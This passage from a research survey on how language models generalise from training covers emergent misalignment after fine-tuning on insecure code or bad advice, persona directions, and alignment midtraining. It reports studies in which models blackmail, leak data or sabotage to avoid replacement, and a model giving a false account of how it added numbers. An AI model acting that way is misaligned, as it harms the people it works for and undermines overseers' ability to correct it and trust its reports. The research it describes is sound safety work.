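This comparison between fine-tuning and prompting was less balanced than Lampinen's, because the prompt held at most 200 examples while fine-tuning used thousands, and because the researchers chose tasks to show what fine-tuning could do. Still, going from 10 to 200 examples in the prompt made little difference. The fine-tuned models were also unreliable. When their training data mixed the outputs of two unnamed functions, they identified the pair more often than chance but still did poorly.

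### One mechanism for right and wrong inferences

A model that connects scattered facts can also connect unrelated ones. In *Generalization or Hallucination?*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned five models on invented people. For a fifth of the people, the training data included two facts, such as the city where they live and the language they speak. For the rest, it included only the first, and the researchers asked the models for the second.

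In one version, the pairs matched the real world, so people in Paris spoke French. In the others, the researchers linked cities to the wrong languages, or linked things with no real connection, such as countries and programming languages. The table shows each model's average rank for the answer that fitted the training pattern, where 0 is first place. There were five possible answers of each type, so a model that had learned only to answer with a language would average 2.

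| Model | City and real language | City and wrong language | Country and programming language | Profession and colour | Sport and music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 1.64 | 0.56 |
| OLMo-7B | 0.07 | 1.33 | 0.15 | 1.84 | 0.17 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 0.13 | 4.55 | 3.63 | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.00 | 2.10 | 1.48 | 1.15 | 1.28 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.00 | 1.18 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.63 |

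The models learned the real connection almost perfectly. They also learned most of the invented ones, though less well, and Qwen missed two. As few as four people with both facts could be enough for the models to learn each pair.

Huang and colleagues explain this with a one-layer transformer. The product of two of its matrices links people to facts, and training tends to keep that product's nuclear norm small. The nuclear norm is the sum of a matrix's singular values, which measure how much the matrix stretches its inputs in different directions. The norm tends to be small when the matrix's columns repeat one another.

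| | Alice | Raul |
|---|---|---|
| Lives in Paris | 1 | 1 |
| Speaks French | 1 | ? |

If the missing entry is 0, the nuclear norm is √5, or about 2.24. If it is 1, Raul's column matches Alice's and the norm falls to 2, the lowest possible value. Training therefore favours the answer that Raul speaks French. The numbers would be the same if the second row were "Codes in Java".

The mechanism can't distinguish a real connection from a coincidence. Prior knowledge can help, which may be why the real languages were easiest to learn. But "hallucination" is a slightly harsh word for the invented cases, because if everyone you had met from one country coded in Java, you might guess that the next person did too. The proof also covers only the one-layer network, so it's unclear how much it explains about the larger models in the table.

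So if a model trained on loans can learn discounting from a few examples, it could also learn an irrelevant pattern, for instance that loans from a certain bank are good value.

### Facts memorised before they mean anything

Rote learning may give a model material that later training can use. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, presented at ICLR, Wu, Das and colleagues (2026) first had a small Qwen model memorise pairs of invented names joined by a meaningless symbol. They then trained it briefly on ordinary questions about some of the pairs, such as "Who is Gene Finley's mother?"

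After the first stage, the model answered 36% of ordinary questions correctly, averaged over five kinds of relationship. After one training pass through 50 of the 100 facts per relationship, all in one phrasing, it answered 76% correctly in phrasings it had not seen. Training on two phrasings instead of one raised this to 93%. The improvement also carried over to German, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese.

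More memorisation before the second stage led to better results later. On facts about authors, models that had gone through the list three times answered 35% of newly phrased questions correctly, while models that had gone through it ten times answered 98%. In another run, eight passes through a single fact in one phrasing were enough to reach 75%.

The second stage taught the model what the symbol meant, which made all the memorised pairs usable at once. A model's failure on a new phrasing is therefore poor evidence of what it could do after a little more training. But the experiment doesn't show that the model could reverse the facts or reason from them in other ways, because the new questions still went from child to mother, as the memorised pairs did.

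### Patterns that the prompt only implies

Learning from the prompt also has limits, especially when the prompt contains evidence for a pattern but never states it. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (ACL 2026), Lepori, Linzen and colleagues placed unrelated words on a grid that the models were not shown, then gave the models a long list of words from a random walk between neighbouring squares. The grid's layout gradually appeared in the models' internal activity, with neighbouring words represented more alike.

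The models often couldn't use this layout. Open models reliably continued the walk when they could do so immediately, but did much worse when the walk was in a user's message and they had to continue it in their reply. They also struggled to apply a rule shown in a few examples, such as moving two squares down, to a new word. The best results on the smaller grid were only about 40%.

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, which wrote out their reasoning, did better when the words lay along a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. When the prompt instead stated each word's coordinates, both Gemini models did the task almost perfectly. They could work out the rule from the examples, so the main difficulty was finding or using the hidden grid.

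Examples from another field can also help or hurt, depending on the model. In *Reason Analogically via Cross-domain Prior Knowledge* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), examples of formal proofs chosen by one method raised the largest Gemma model's score on a different kind of logic puzzle by 12.3 points, but raised the smallest model's score by only 0.3 points.

The advantage of the prompt is clearest when the prompt states the rule outright. For example, a prompt that includes the present value formula is a much easier test than one with ten solved loans and no explanation.

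### Flipped labels during pre-training

Sometimes the prompt shows a rule that conflicts with what a model has learned. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave models film reviews with the labels flipped, so that "a great movie" was labelled negative and "terrible film" positive. A model that follows the examples should call the next favourable review negative, while one that relies on what it memorised will call it positive.

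The researchers tested OLMo3, an open model whose developers released copies saved throughout pre-training. Across these copies, the model often switched suddenly between the memorised labels and the rule in the prompt, rather than moving steadily towards the rule. Larger models followed the prompt more often, but they also switched back on harder tasks.

In an extreme case, an arithmetic prompt contained three sums whose answers happened to be 1, 2 and 3, and then asked for 68 − 60. Continuing the sequence would give 4, but the correct answer is 8. The 32-billion-parameter OLMo3 got 81% of such questions right after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, none after 2.19 trillion, and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion.

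Random noise is an unlikely explanation, because ordinary test scores stayed stable throughout and one more training step barely changed the results. Wen and colleagues hypothesize that general and shallow procedures compete for limited space in the network, and that recent training data determines which prevails.

The same instability affected fine-tuning. When the researchers repeated Treutlein's tests with hidden functions and cities, success depended on which saved copy of the model they started from. How well mathematics training transferred also depended on the copy. After the same post-training, a copy saved at 4.5 trillion tokens scored 36.3% on advanced science questions, while one saved at 4.9 trillion scored 29.8%. Some of the disagreement between post-training studies might therefore come from the base models rather than the methods.

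### Knowing present value and thinking of it

Smith's two models had probably learned present value but did not use it on the refrigerator loan. None of these experiments tested present value, so applying their results to his loans is an interpretation. Unlike a prompt that asks for the formula or says to use it, a question about a refrigerator doesn't name the principle, so the model has to recognize from the borrower's situation that it applies.

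Training may give a model less practice at this. A textbook exercise usually comes in a chapter whose title names the method, so the reader sees "present value" before the problem. *Latent learning* (2025) makes the related suggestion that information stored in a network's weights may stay tied to the task or format in which the network learned it. But pre-training data also include people asking about loans and getting good advice, so this can't be the whole explanation. Adding up the payments may also be a stronger habit, like choosing the practised names in Lampinen's test.

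Research on other subjects supports the idea that models don't always use what they know. *From Storage to Access* (2026) cites evidence that asking a model directly underestimates how much it can recall. In *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (2026), six models became more accurate as hints became more explicit, while comparable control hints made no difference, so the content of the hints must have mattered, not just the attention they drew to part of the question.

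Recognising when a familiar method doesn't apply seems to be especially hard. *Physical regime changes expose formula misuse in large language models* (2026) used 425 physics problems whose numbers made the standard method invalid. Asked directly whether the method was valid, Qwen3-8B judged it invalid in only 1.6% of the problems, DeepSeek V4 Flash in 13.4%, and Qwen3.5-9B in 18.1%. None of the three used extended reasoning, which might have helped. Adding up the payments on loans of different lengths is a similar mistake, because it also uses a familiar method where it doesn't apply.

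Researchers could adapt the same study's design to questions about loans. They could ask each question with no help, with an instruction to recall relevant formulas first, with a handbook of sixty financial formulas, and with only the present value formula. If a model succeeds only after the instruction to recall, it had already learned the formula but needed prompting to recall it. If it fails with the handbook but succeeds with the single formula, it probably has trouble recognising which formula applies. If it fails even with the single formula, the problem is applying it.

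The prompts should probably not include solved loan problems as examples. *In-Context Examples Suppress Scientific Knowledge Recall in LLMs* (2026) warns that examples can make a model less likely to recall a scientific formula it has learned, and the same could happen with a financial formula.

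## When narrow training spreads widely, and what directs the spread

Smith expects a correction on one loan to affect only that loan. But in some experiments, fine-tuning on narrow examples changed a model's answers on subjects that never came up in training. Most of these experiments concern a model's conduct, such as whether it gives harmful advice, rather than its skill at a procedure like discounting. They still bear on his prediction, and some test what determines these broader effects.

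### Insecure code and unrelated questions

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned chatbots on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. The models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, as Nadaf recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026). Researchers call this emergent misalignment, where misalignment means behavior that conflicts with the intentions of a model's developers.

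Most answers stayed normal. Betley's group judged 20% of answers misaligned on eight questions they had selected, and 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that training on secure code had no such effect, so practice at writing code was not the cause. Another control presented the same insecure code as material for a security course, and the models' other answers stayed largely unchanged. The code was nearly identical, but it would help someone studying flaws and harm someone who wanted a working program. The models must therefore have learned something from the examples besides how to write the code.

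Like the loan pairs with equal terms, the examples fit more than one rule. The models could learn a narrow rule, to write insecure code, or a broad one, to act against the user's interests. They partly learned the broad rule, so they learned more than case-specific answers.

Other researchers have produced the same effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports tips. Nadaf found that training a model on the financial advice made harmful answers to medical questions more likely, and that training on the medical advice did the same for financial questions.

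Harmful content may not be the only cause, however. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on chemistry questions from a public forum, paired with either the most upvoted or the most downvoted answer. Both versions caused some broad misalignment, though the downvoted answers caused more. Zhang and colleagues point out that any further fine-tuning can erode a model's earlier safety training, which might explain why even the upvoted answers had an effect.

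### A reckless speaker inside the model

One explanation is that fine-tuning changes the kind of author the model imitates. Text comes from many kinds of authors, so a model needs some representation of who is writing to predict it well. Bad advice is evidence of a reckless author, while flawed code written for a security course is not, and a model that imitates a reckless author will be reckless on every subject.

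Nadaf tested this idea on a Qwen model with 14 billion weights, before any harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf ran the same responses through the model twice, once after describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after describing the same speaker as careful. Since the responses didn't change, any difference in the model's internal activity had to come from the description. The main directions of this difference were similar in four unrelated domains, including code and sports. Their overlap was 0.513 on a scale where 1 is complete overlap, compared with about 0.0008 expected for random directions.

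Nadaf then removed these directions from the model's activity throughout fine-tuning. The activity at each point is a list of 5,120 numbers, h. If the columns of a matrix U are perpendicular directions of length one that span the persona subspace (the set of directions linked to the speaker's character), the edit replaces h with

h − UUᵀh

which has no component along any of those directions.

| What Nadaf did | Answers judged misaligned |
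|---|---|
| Fine-tuned the model on harmful data | 27.7% |
| Did the same, with the persona directions removed | 0.0% |
| Did the same, with as many random directions removed | 27.5% |
| Added the persona directions to the original model, without fine-tuning | up to 45.4% |

The last row is important because the original model had learned nothing harmful from fine-tuning. It was already capable of behaving badly, and adding the directions was enough to make it do so.

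The zero in the table doesn't establish that removing the persona directions confined the lesson to one subject. With those directions removed, the model also stopped giving the bad advice it was training on, so the edit may have prevented it from learning to be reckless about anything. Removing the same directions after fine-tuning eliminated only about a third of the misalignment.

The theory also fit poorly with the contrast that inspired it. When Nadaf fine-tuned the model on Betley's code, 1.8% to 5.2% of answers were misaligned after the plain version and 4.5% to 8.0% after the educational one, the opposite of the expected order. A measure of the first training step showed a small difference in the expected direction. All of these results come from a single model.

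### Resemblance to the training data

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) argues that bad conduct spreads to a new prompt to the extent that the prompt resembles the training data, and rejects the idea that the model acquires a general evil character.

Researchers fine-tuned six models on insecure code or bad advice, in 12 combinations of model and dataset, and tested them on 822 prompts from real chatbot conversations. To measure how closely each test prompt resembled the training prompts, they recorded the model's internal activity on it before the harmful training and compared that with the average activity on the training prompts. The distance between the two was 1 − cos θ, where θ is the angle between them. After training, closer prompts tended to draw more harmful answers. The average rank correlation was −0.73, where −1 would mean that distance predicted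 the order perfectly. For the same models without the harmful training, it was close to zero.

That figure probably overstates how well distance predicts the answer to any single prompt. The researchers averaged the prompts in groups of up to 20 before calculating it, and they reported the result from whichever layer of each network gave the strongest correlation. Zhang and colleagues used a different method on individual questions and predicted 20% to 50% of the variation in behavior from the model's activity before fine-tuning.

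The format of the training data strongly affected how much misalignment it caused. Li, Dai and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as code to complete, and insecure code as advice, while keeping the content. On average, the code versions caused about half as much misalignment as the advice versions, presumably because the test questions look more like requests for advice than programming tasks. Lin's models also transferred poorly from graphs to ordinary language.

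The researchers also looked for a common direction of misalignment in the fine-tuned models. In one Olmo model, training on medical advice and on financial advice shifted activity in similar directions (cosine 0.77), but the directions for medical advice and insecure code were nearly unrelated (cosine −0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 15.3%.

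The two explanations conflict less than their supporters' conclusions suggest. Nadaf's directions come from descriptions of a speaker, while Li and Dai's group measured what fine-tuning had changed. Fine-tuning could activate a model's general representation of a reckless speaker most strongly on prompts like the training examples. This is a guess, but it would fit Nadaf's results, in which the fine-tuned model never misbehaved on some questions and misbehaved almost half the time on others.

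A larger comparison shows how much the effect depends on the model. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad conduct, including deception and discrimination. They left out test questions from the same domain as the training data. If r is the rate of some bad conduct before fine-tuning and r′ the rate afterwards, their score is

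Δ = (r′ − r)/(1 − r)

A rise from 20% to 40% gives 0.25, because the increase is a quarter of the distance from 20% to the worst possible rate, 100%.

The average score ranged from 0.565 for a Ministral model with 14 billion weights to 0.001 for a Qwen model with 27 billion, with no clear relation to size. Insecure code, the dataset that started this research, caused no misaligned answers on Betley's eight questions, but it did increase discrimination. So the effects of narrow training can spread widely, but they won't necessarily do so with a given model and dataset.

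Some of these differences may come from the fine-tuning method. Domingues and colleagues trained a small set of added weights, which were attached to fewer parts of the Qwen model than of the others. They ran each combination only once. The Ministral model also lost nearly seven percentage points on ordinary ability tests, so some of its worse answers may reflect confusion. Domingues and colleagues conclude that the reason narrow fine-tuning generalises so broadly "remains open", because supporters of each explanation have tested it on different models and data.

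### Cheese, and what the model read first

If the same examples can teach different lessons, the documents a model was trained on earlier might determine which one it learns. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, tested this. A model spec is a document describing how a developer wants a model to behave. Developers usually train a model on examples of that behaviour. In model spec midtraining, the model first learns to predict a large collection of artificial documents that discuss the spec and the reasons for it, then trains on the examples.

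In the simplest experiment, the researchers wrote two specs that recommended the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. One spec attributed these preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other to a liking for American things. The researchers trained two copies of a small Llama model, each on documents about a different spec, then fine-tuned both on identical conversations about cheese.

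The copies generalised differently. The first preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Copies given the documents but no cheese training showed these values less. The cheese examples therefore changed responses on topics far from cheese, and the documents determined how those responses changed.

This shows how a learner's earlier experience can affect which principle it learns when its examples fit more than one. It differs from learning a principle from examples alone, because the documents described the value in words. Similarly, trainers who have only equal-term loan pairs could first give the model documents that use discounting to explain each right answer. The model might then be less likely to learn to compare totals, though nobody has tried this with loans.

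The researchers also tried the method on a higher-stakes test. A model working as a company's email agent discovers that the company may replace it and has a chance to prevent this by doing something harmful, such as leaking data. The fine-tuning examples were single exchanges with a user, with no tools or emails. The spec covered why fear of replacement can distort judgment and why good ends don't justify harmful means.

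| Training | Harmful conduct, Qwen2.5-32B | Harmful conduct, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither documents nor examples | 68% | 54% |
| Examples with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then examples | 5% | 7% |

Neither the documents nor the examples alone came close to the result of using both. The forum version of *Model Spec Midtraining* explains that the training here started from finished chat models, although the method is meant for base models.

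The documents helped less as the number of examples grew. With up to 80,000 examples that included written reasoning, Qwen3-32B reached almost zero harmful conduct without the documents. They had made learning about ten times as efficient for that model, but enough examples could replace them on this test. A harder test might still have shown a difference, since both versions had almost no room left to improve on this one.

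### Bare rules, explained rules and more rules

Explaining a rule takes space that a developer could use to list more cases. Li, Wichers and colleagues compared the two options with three specs built on the same five rules. The first gave only the rules, the second added the reasons for each rule, and the third divided each rule into many narrower ones and was as long as the second. The amount of training text was the same for all three.

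Both longer specs led to less harmful conduct than the bare rules did. The spec with reasons did better than the one with narrower rules on one failure, in which a model reinterprets a safety rule to justify the harm the rule is supposed to prevent. On Qwen2.5-32B, this happened in 20% of cases with the bare rules, 12% with the narrower rules and 2% with reasons. On Qwen3-32B, the figures were 6%, 2% and zero.

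The comparison modestly supports the idea that a lesson generalises further when it is taught through reasons than through rules. It also supports the rival idea that covering more cases in training helps, because the narrower rules did help, and Smith would see them as something like training on more of the questions individually.

### Demonstrations with and without reasons

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a related comparison that Anthropic ran on its own models. The tests put Claude in fictional situations where it could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, whose pre-training ended before Anthropic published these scenarios, so it can't have memorised them.

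The researchers first generated thousands of situations very similar to the tests and fine-tuned the model only on responses in which it behaved well. They then produced better responses by adding instructions to the prompt, such as to be open about uncertainty and to work within established rules, and deleted those instructions before training. In the new responses, the model discussed the ethics of the situation, whereas in many of the old ones it had just ignored the chance to misbehave.

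| Extra training | Amount of text (tokens) | Harmful conduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good behaviour in situations like the tests | about 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with reasons and more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users with ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on ten thousand examples of the right action in situations similar to the one tested reduced harmful conduct by only about a third, which is roughly what Smith would predict. Adding reasons to the same kind of example reduced it much more.

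In the advice conversations, a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and Claude explained what the user should consider. Claude had no tools and faced no threat to itself. The most surprising result was that training on these conversations worked as well as training on 28 times as much text about situations like the tests. The model trained on the advice conversations also did best on a broader, automated assessment of conduct.

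Psychologists would probably call this far transfer. But the advice and the tests both concern whether a good goal justifies breaking the rules, so a dataset on an unrelated topic, such as table manners, would have been a harder test.

It is also unclear whether the reasons made the difference, because the added instructions changed the tone, caution and values of the responses as well as how much they explained. In the advice dataset, the researchers had Claude rewrite every response to fit Anthropic's constitution, the company's version of a model spec. Without that step, the rate of harmful conduct was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training, even though the conversations dealt with the same dilemmas, so the content of the advice mattered. To isolate the effect of reasons, researchers would need to compare responses that recommend the same action with good reasons, poor reasons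 and none.

Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on artificial situations like the ones in a blackmail evaluation, and its rate of blackmail fell almost to zero. But according to Kutasov and colleagues, in situations far from that training it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the two Claude 4.6 models. This isn't a controlled comparison, because the later models differ from Sonnet 4.5 in other ways too, but the blackmail score alone would have missed the remaining misbehavior.

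Sonnet 4 showed a similar dependence on surface features, behaving considerably worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The researchers suspect that the unfamiliar situation made safety training less effective, so the model continued the scenario as if it were a dramatic story about an AI.

Training a base model on documents about the constitution and on fiction about AIs that behave well reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, even though none of the stories was specifically about blackmail. The training was meant to change what the model expects of stories about AIs. In a separate experiment, the benefits of the constitution documents persisted through later RL.

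### Tests by other groups

Anthropic tested its own methods on its own scenarios and had a strong interest in the outcome. Kutasov and colleagues also acknowledge that three scenarios are a small sample of the ways an AI system can misbehave. Results from other groups are therefore especially useful, and they are mixed.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team adapted both methods to Gemini 3 Flash. Fine-tuning on single exchanges, mostly about difficult advice, improved conduct on all four of the team's safety tests, which included long conversations, tool use and deliberate pressure. Midtraining improved conduct on most of the tests, but only after weeks of failed attempts. Early versions of the model could list the desired traits before they reliably showed them.

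The DeepMind team also saw a lesson spread too far. Its examples showed the model asking for clarification when a user's question was unclear. Each example was sensible, but nothing in the data showed when not to ask, and the model learned to ask all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?"

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports a mostly negative result. The researchers trained one copy of a model about the size of o4-mini on 340 million tokens of documents about AIs that behave well, and another copy on documents about AIs that behave badly. They then gave both copies further training in reasoning. The copies behaved differently on questions close to the documents, but not consistently in realistic conversations or tasks with tools. On some tests, the copy trained on documents about badly behaved AIs behaved better.

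These documents were stories and articles about particular dilemmas, not explanations of a spec, and OpenAI left out safety training to isolate their effect. The result is consistent with the view that documents need suitable demonstrations afterwards, and it suggests that training on documents about good conduct achieves little by itself.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested how documents and examples interact. Their models assigned ships to trade routes, and could either follow a charter of seven rules or pursue profit by choosing the cheapest ship. The researchers trained each model on 190 million tokens of documents about one of these motives, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice. On new cases where the motives conflicted, the model trained on charter documents followed the charter 90% of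 the time, and the model trained on profit documents chose profit 92% of the time, which agrees with the cheese experiment.

The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with cases that favoured the opposite motive. Charter-following fell from 90% to 13%, and profit-seeking in the other model fell from 92% to 46%.

Baines and colleagues present this as a sign of how fragile the effect of midtraining is. A good learner might also respond this way, because the other 98% of the examples fitted both motives, while the 164 new ones all supported the same one. The result is still worrying for developers, because a few mistaken examples could undo much careful preparation. The charter model also continued to recite and endorse the charter after it had mostly stopped following it.

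Another experiment bears more directly on whether a model can extend what it has learned. The researchers fine-tuned models on clear demonstrations of five of the seven rules covered in the documents. The models followed those five almost perfectly. On the other two, the documents raised success from 19% to 53% for the largest model, GLM-4.5-Air, and from 26% to 37% for a Gemma model with 27 billion weights. The gains were smaller when the documents described these two rules without examples of anyone following them. So the models carried over some of what they had read, but they did not reliably follow rules that had not been demonstrated.

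Later training can also remove the benefit. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, found that the gain from documents about values disappeared after fine-tuning on 5,000 unrelated examples. Anthropic's gains lasted through RL, but that RL was aimed at harmless behaviour, which was in line with the earlier training.

### Why conduct might spread further than a procedure

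A small model trained on planning problems in ten domains solved none in two new domains, while training on insecure code changed how some models answered questions about everyday life. Nobody has shown why, and the explanations below are conjecture.

Conduct may spread more easily than planning skills because the model already has it. Nadaf made a model misbehave without fine-tuning it, just by pushing it along existing directions, so fine-tuning perhaps changes how often a model uses a disposition without having to build it. But a model may have no planning procedure for an unfamiliar domain, and changing its preferences can't supply one.

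Conduct is also relevant to almost every answer. A model can be careless or considerate when answering questions about medicine, travel or code, but it can plan a ferry's route only when the question involves a ferry. In terms of Cheng's account of transfer after RL, questions about conduct may overlap more with one another. That would also explain why bad conduct spreads more to prompts that resemble the training data.

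Part of the contrast may come from how researchers score the results. One harmful answer in five is an alarming amount of spread. But a model that gets each step of a plan right 80% of the time will complete a ten-step plan only about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰), and partly correct plans get no credit on the planning test. A slight shift in conduct is therefore much easier to detect than a slight improvement in a procedure.

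The refrigerator loan resembles both cases. Discounting is a procedure, but GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 could apparently do it already and didn't use it. If training only had to make them more inclined to discount, the habit might spread as readily as a disposition does. It might also spread as indiscriminately as the requests for clarification did, so that the models discount even when borrowers only want to know their total repayment.

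To separate these possibilities, researchers could fine-tune one copy of a model on correct choices between loans, a second on the same choices with reasons, and a third on documents about discounting and then the choices alone. They would then ask all three the school roof question, which requires discounting, and a question about total repayments, which does not. Only a copy that answers both correctly has learned when the principle applies, since one that discounts in both cases has just picked up a habit.

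## What the inside of a model shows about rules and memorised cases

A model could answer both the school roof question and the total repayment question correctly in several ways. The model might discount the payments, recall a textbook problem with similar figures, or use a rough rule that happens to work here. Researchers can get evidence that test answers don't provide by recording the model's internal activity while it answers, then changing that activity to see how the answer changes.

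Nanda and colleagues looked inside their small network and found that it used a single general method for addition that wraps around, as hours do on a clock. A large pre-trained model may add quite differently.

### Subtraction by many partial rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined four pre-trained models, including the versions of Llama 3 with 8 and 70 billion weights. The models had to complete short problems such as "226 − 68 =" immediately, without a chain of thought.

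To find the parts that mattered, the researchers ran a model on a problem whose answer was 158, and replaced the activity of a single part with its activity on another problem, such as 21 + 17. If the model became less likely to answer 158 and more likely to answer 38, that part was important. In the smaller Llama model, about 200 neurons (single units in the network's calculation) in each of 16 layers, or about 1.5% of each layer, were enough to produce correct answers.

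An automated procedure matched 91% of the important neurons to simple patterns. One neuron was active in subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and others responded to features such as an even first number. Each neuron slightly raised the scores of certain answers, and the correct answer usually had the highest total.

An invented example shows how this can work. Suppose one rule limits the answer to 226 − 68 to numbers between 150 and 180, and another limits it to numbers ending in 8. That leaves 158, 168 and 178. A third rule limits the answer to numbers with a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, so only 158 remains. None of these rules is a method for subtraction, but together they give the answer, and each also helps with thousands of other problems.

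Nikankin and colleagues tested this account by switching off all the neurons for one pattern at a time. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 points, from about 95%, on problems that fitted the pattern, and by less on other problems. In another model, switching off 25 neurons per layer, chosen to match the problem, reduced accuracy to almost zero.

"Arithmetic Without Algorithms" concludes that the models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or a store of memorised answers. About 500,000 sums of two whole numbers total 1,000 or less, so 3,200 neurons could not cover them all by storing one sum each. The method was also unreliable. The problems that the Llama model got wrong had more matching neurons, on average, than those it got right, but those neurons gave the correct answer slightly less support.

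The researchers chose which patterns to look for, so they could have missed a more unified method. These models also process a number like 226 as a single symbol, which makes it hard to work column by column, as children do at school. Models that process one digit at a time might learn something closer to this method.

### Two paths to 95

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built an approximate copy of the model out of 30 million features, many of which are active only for a recognisable concept. They traced how these features affected one another on a particular prompt, then checked the result by changing the features' activity in the original model.

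For 36 + 59, they found two paths that ran in parallel.

| | Path for the size | Path for the last digit |
|---|---|---|
| What it uses | One number is near 36 and the other near 60 | One number ends in 6 and the other in 9 |
| What it produces | The sum is near 92 | The sum ends in 5 |

The only number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95, since 85 is seven away. The first path can therefore be off by a few units without causing a mistake.

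When the researchers asked how it had got 95, the model said it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1, then added the tens, which is the method taught in school. Its internal activity showed no sign of this. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition from explanations in its training data, and learned to add through a separate process. A model's account of how it compared two loans is therefore weak evidence of how it actually did so.

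The approximate sizes resemble the ranges that Nikankin's group found. Lindsey and colleagues also found that the model used its feature for adding a 6 and a 9 in text with no plus sign. In a table of astronomical measurements, it was active where a period began at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes, so the next number was 45. It was also active in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36, or 1995.

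The researchers then replaced this feature with the one for adding a 9 and a 9, and the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. So the model was using the feature to work out the date and had not simply memorised the citation.

Models can also use memorised and calculated answers together. To complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model first activated features for Texas and then features for Austin. A more direct association between Dallas and Austin also contributed. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered Sacramento.

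These examples are selected successes. The method gave satisfying results on only about a quarter of the prompts that Lindsey and colleagues tried, and even then it captured a small part of what the model was doing. The examples also don't explain how the model recognises that a citation calls for addition. That kind of recognition is also the harder part of Smith's loan problem.

### Removing what fine-tuning changed

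Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE as a Crystal Ball*, used similar features to study fine-tuning. They trained a Qwen model on 817 worked mathematics problems and found that 100 features accounted for a quarter of the total change in feature activity. Setting the most changed features to zero quickly lowered the model's mathematics score, while doing the same to random features lowered it only slightly.

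The random comparison is a weak control, because most features are inactive on any given text and removing them should have little effect. A better control would remove features that are just as active on mathematics problems but barely changed during training.

The researchers could also identify many of these features before fine-tuning. They put worked solutions in the prompt and recorded which features changed most, and 57 of the top 100 were also in the top 100 after fine-tuning. They scored other subjects by how strongly each involved the predicted features. In each of three models, these scores had a correlation above 0.7 with the later changes in test results on those subjects.

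This is close to the stronger test that Cheng's theory of overlap needed, though for SFT instead of RL. Because the score can't be negative, it can suggest that training on loans will affect answers about pensions, but not whether those answers will get better or worse.

### Which documents influence an answer

Researchers can also trace an answer back to the training data. A model that retrieves answers should depend on documents that contain them, while one that has learned a procedure should depend on documents that explain or use it. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, using two Cohere models with 7 and 35 billion weights.

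The direct way to measure a document's influence would be to delete it, train the model again and compare the results, which is far too expensive to do for millions of documents. Influence functions estimate the effect from the finished model:

influence of document x = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

- θ stands for the model's weights, and L(x, θ) is the model's error in predicting document x. Its gradient, ∇L, shows how the document pushes on each weight.
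- H describes how sharply the total training error curves as the weights change. It determines how far a given push actually moves them.
- f is the log-probability of the model's answer, and ∇f shows how that would change if the weights moved.

A positive result means giving the document more weight in training would have made the answer more likely. But the formula assumes small changes, and H is too large to calculate exactly. The researchers approximated it, treated the layers as independent, and left out the attention layers, which move information between words. They also ignored post-training and examined only a sample of 5 million pre-training documents. As a check, they removed the most influential documents from a smaller fine-tuning dataset and retrained the model. Its accuracy fell significantly more than when they removed documents at random.

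Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 mathematical ones. Some of the mathematical questions asked for the slope of a line through two points. For the points (2, 3) and (5, 9), the slope is (9 − 3)/(5 − 2), or 2.

| Among the most influential documents | 7 billion weights | 35 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Answer to a factual question in the top 500 | 55% of questions | 30% of questions |
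| Answer to a mathematical question in the top 500 | found twice | never found |
| Method for finding a slope in the top 100 | 16 of 20 slope questions | 20 of 20 slope questions |

One influential document was a short computer program for finding the equation of a line. Documents that influenced one slope question also tended to influence the others, even though the numbers were different. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, the researchers found documents in the sample with the answer to one of the steps, but these documents were not among the most influential.

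Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that the models might instead depend on rare documents that a small sample would miss. They consider this unlikely, partly because the documents they found were so clearly relevant. Some of the similarity between questions seemed to come from how the models laid out their steps, but most seemed to come from the procedure.

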